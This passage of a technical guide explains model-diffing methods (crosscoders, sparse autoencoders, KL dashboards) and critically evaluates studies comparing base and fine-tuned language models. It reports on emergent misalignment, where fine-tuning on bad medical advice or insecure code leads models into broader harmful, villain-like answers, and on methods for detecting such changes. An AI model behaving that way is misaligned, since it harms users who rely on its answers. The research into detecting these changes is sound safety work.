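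If an exclusive feature seems inert, the next test is to compute its attribution on many of the fine-tuned model's own answers, then steer with it on the prompts where attribution is highest, using random features for comparison. If steering has no effect there either, the feature may still describe a difference in how the models represent text, but it shouldn't appear in an explanation of their behaviour.

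### A new behaviour with no exclusive feature

If a crosscoder finds no exclusive features, it may have missed the change, as standard BatchTopK crosscoders did in about half of the model organisms that Kassem and colleagues tested. It may also have been at the wrong layer, or its text may not have included the behaviour. The reconstruction-error test can show whether the crosscoder's dictionary is missing something.

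Fine-tuning may instead have made an existing feature more active. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* gives an example. Its sparse autoencoders were trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct before the models were fine-tuned on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice, so the autoencoders' features can't be products of that fine-tuning. Features for villains and gaslighting became more active afterward, and the post concludes that they help to produce the models' broader misalignment. This partly replicates earlier OpenAI research on GPT-4o.

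A standard crosscoder gives each feature a single strength shared by both models, which can hide this kind of change. The next test is to run each model's activations separately through an autoencoder trained on the base model and list the features whose average strength rose most on the prompts that show the behaviour. Attribution and steering can then narrow the list. If steering with the base model's features doesn't produce the behaviour, the concept may be new, and an autoencoder trained on the activation difference is worth trying.

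### Gemma 2 9B before and after SimPO

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compares the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further with SimPO, which teaches a model to prefer the answers people like. The paper uses a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 features, trained at layer 20 on 200 million tokens of web text and chat. No feature had a relative decoder norm below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the list of features specific to one model was empty. Most features had norms between 0.3 and 0.6.

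They suggest that further training of an instruction-tuned model changes its preferences without adding new representations. That is plausible, but the standard crosscoder handles small changes poorly, which could produce the same result. They didn't test the two explanations against each other.

Boughorbel and colleagues instead compared each model with the pretrained model they both came from, and found 113 features exclusive to the instruction-tuned model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus described each feature from the texts that activated it most and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories in seven classes. The researchers then compared the share of features in each category with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous models' answers.

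SimPO raised the overall rating by 20 points, equivalent to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. After LMArena's correction for style, such as length and formatting, the gain was 15 points. The next table lists some of the feature categories alongside the ratings. The feature counts are calculated from the published percentages, which match whole numbers out of 112 and 89.

| Category | Features before SimPO | Features after SimPO | Published change in share | Rating change | Rating change, style corrected |
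|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% | +12 | +8 |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | +57.3% | +25 to +40 (Russian, German, Chinese) | +15 to +27 |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% | +19 | +6 |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% | No such category | No such category |
| Safety and moderation (whole class) | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | No such category | No such category |

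The percentages make the changes look much larger than the counts do. The share of safety features rose by 32.8%, but this reflects one additional feature and a smaller total. The rise is 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.6 if we treat the features as independent draws, so it could easily be chance. Boughorbel and colleagues take the fall in hallucination detection as a possible sign that SimPO sacrificed some self-monitoring, but that fall is based on three features.

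The changes in features also match the ratings only loosely. Instruction following had the largest increase in features but one of the smallest gains in rating. Code features became rarer while the coding rating rose. Mathematics fits better, since its rating fell by 12 points after the style correction and the class of features that includes technical abilities shrank. Ratings for Japanese and Korean fell, but no feature reflected this, perhaps because the crosscoder's training text contained little of either language.

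The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, so some of the difference between the lists may be random variation in training. Training each crosscoder a second time would show how much. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't establish that the features caused the ratings, and they report no steering experiments. The study is useful for forming hypotheses about SimPO, but the feature counts don't explain why people preferred its answers.

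### MNEME: predicting side effects

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which abilities a model would lose or which harms it would gain, without seeing the fine-tuning data. Their system, MNEME, trains a BatchTopK crosscoder at layer 14 on about 200 million tokens of general text or chat. It marks each feature as amplified, suppressed or unchanged, has Llama 3.1 70B describe the features, and shortens each description to a one- or two-word label, such as "religion". The researchers then checked whether the labels matched what had changed.

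The first test used unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to forget hazardous material on biology, chemistry and computer security. They then compared MNEME's categories with the subjects in which the models did worse on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. MNEME's accuracy was 92% to 98%, compared with 47% for random choices. GPT-4o, used as a baseline to guess the affected subjects from the training topic, also did much worse than MNEME.

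The second test used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, fine-tuned to write insecure code. After this training, about 4.7% of its answers to unrelated evaluation prompts were harmful. MNEME reached 92.2% accuracy on the subjects that got worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, but found only 63% of them. Its accuracy on harmful behaviour was 68.2%. The third test used Llama 2 7B Chat, which can become less safe after training on ordinary instructions. MNEME scored 92.9%, slightly below GPT-4o's guess, which scored 94.1%.

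MNEME's scores for harmful behaviour in the second and third tests show how many harmful changes it can find, but not how many harmless changes it would report as harmful. In both tests, it had no false alarms, and its accuracy equalled its recall, the share of true cases that it found. When a method misses some cases but has no false alarms, its accuracy can equal its recall only if the test contained nothing that it should have rejected, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

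The paper also gives two different figures for emergent misalignment, 50% in the introduction and 68.2% in the results. Its formula for marking features as amplified can miss real amplification because it fits each model's activations with that model's own decoder direction. If a feature is twice as strong in the fine-tuned model, and the crosscoder correctly represents this with a decoder direction twice as long, the fitted values are equal and the feature counts as unchanged. Latent Scaling, as Minder and colleagues define it, avoids this by using one direction for both models. The unlearning test isn't affected because it used decoder norms instead.

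Kassem and colleagues describe MNEME's findings as correlational, so the method is probably best used to choose what to test next. If many suppressed features concern chemistry, a developer can give the fine-tuned model a chemistry exam, which takes far less time than training the crosscoder. Running the full system makes more sense when the developer does not know which of many subjects to examine.

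### From a changed token to a feature

KL dashboards connect the two levels more directly, by starting from a token on which the models disagree. The researchers who introduced them trained a sparse autoencoder with 18,000 features on the difference between the chat and base activations at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They then chose a position with a high KL divergence and calculated, for each feature direction $v$, how fast the divergence changes as $v$ is added to the base model's activation:

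$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_B^{\,h+\lambda v}\,\Vert\,p_F\right)\Big|_{\lambda=0}$$

The feature with the most negative value is the one that brings the base model towards the chat model fastest.

In one example, the chat model was refusing an inappropriate request to translate a phrase, and the divergence between the two models was high at the word "you". The base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99 at that point. It translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark and 71% of the time when it continued from "you", so this one word accounts for part of the refusal. Steering the base model with the chosen feature raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence.

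A dashboard reverses the search. For a given feature, it collects the high-KL positions where the feature ranks among the top three and lists the tokens that the chat model favours most, measured by

$$p_F(v)\,\ln\frac{p_F(v)}{p_B(v)}$$

where $v$ is now a token. A second list, with the two models swapped, shows the tokens that the chat model avoids. An ordinary list of texts that activate a feature shows only when it fires, whereas the dashboard also shows what happens to the next word.

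For one feature, the word "concerns" kept appearing in the list of avoided tokens. The researchers tested this with a hybrid that used the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model afterwards. Given a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with the feature reduced this to 2%. A search for words the feature makes more likely could easily have missed this effect, which is a good reason to look for suppressed words before calling a feature inert.

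Because the formula multiplies by the token's probability, it favours changes that affect common outputs. The token in the Diff Mining example, whose probability rose to one in a million, contributes less than 0.00001. Dashboards are therefore better for explaining visible differences than for finding hidden ones. The dashboard work was a two-week project with a few selected examples, and the write-up calls its findings preliminary. A base model and its chat version had too many differences for the method to isolate easily, so the write-up recommends comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

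### Open toolkits

Researchers don't have to write all of this code from scratch. The diffing-toolkit repository, from the science-of-finetuning project, is meant to let them run several diffing methods and evaluate them on models with known changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and Kocher and colleagues both list it as the location of their code. When the developers announced the toolkit, they warned that its code was changing rapidly, so a report should state which version it used.

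For work with crosscoders alone, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* comes with trained weights, a demonstration notebook and a small training program in the repository crosscoder-model-diff-replication. A larger crosscoder for the same two Gemma models, *gemma-2-2b-crosscoder-l13-mu4.1e-02-lr1e-04*, loads in a few lines of code through a modified version of the library dictionary_learning. Its name seems to include the weight of a sparsity penalty, which would make it an L1 crosscoder. If so, it is fine for learning how the tools work, but most of the features it marks as exclusive to the chat model are probably not exclusive to it. A BatchTopK version is a better choice for studying chat training itself.
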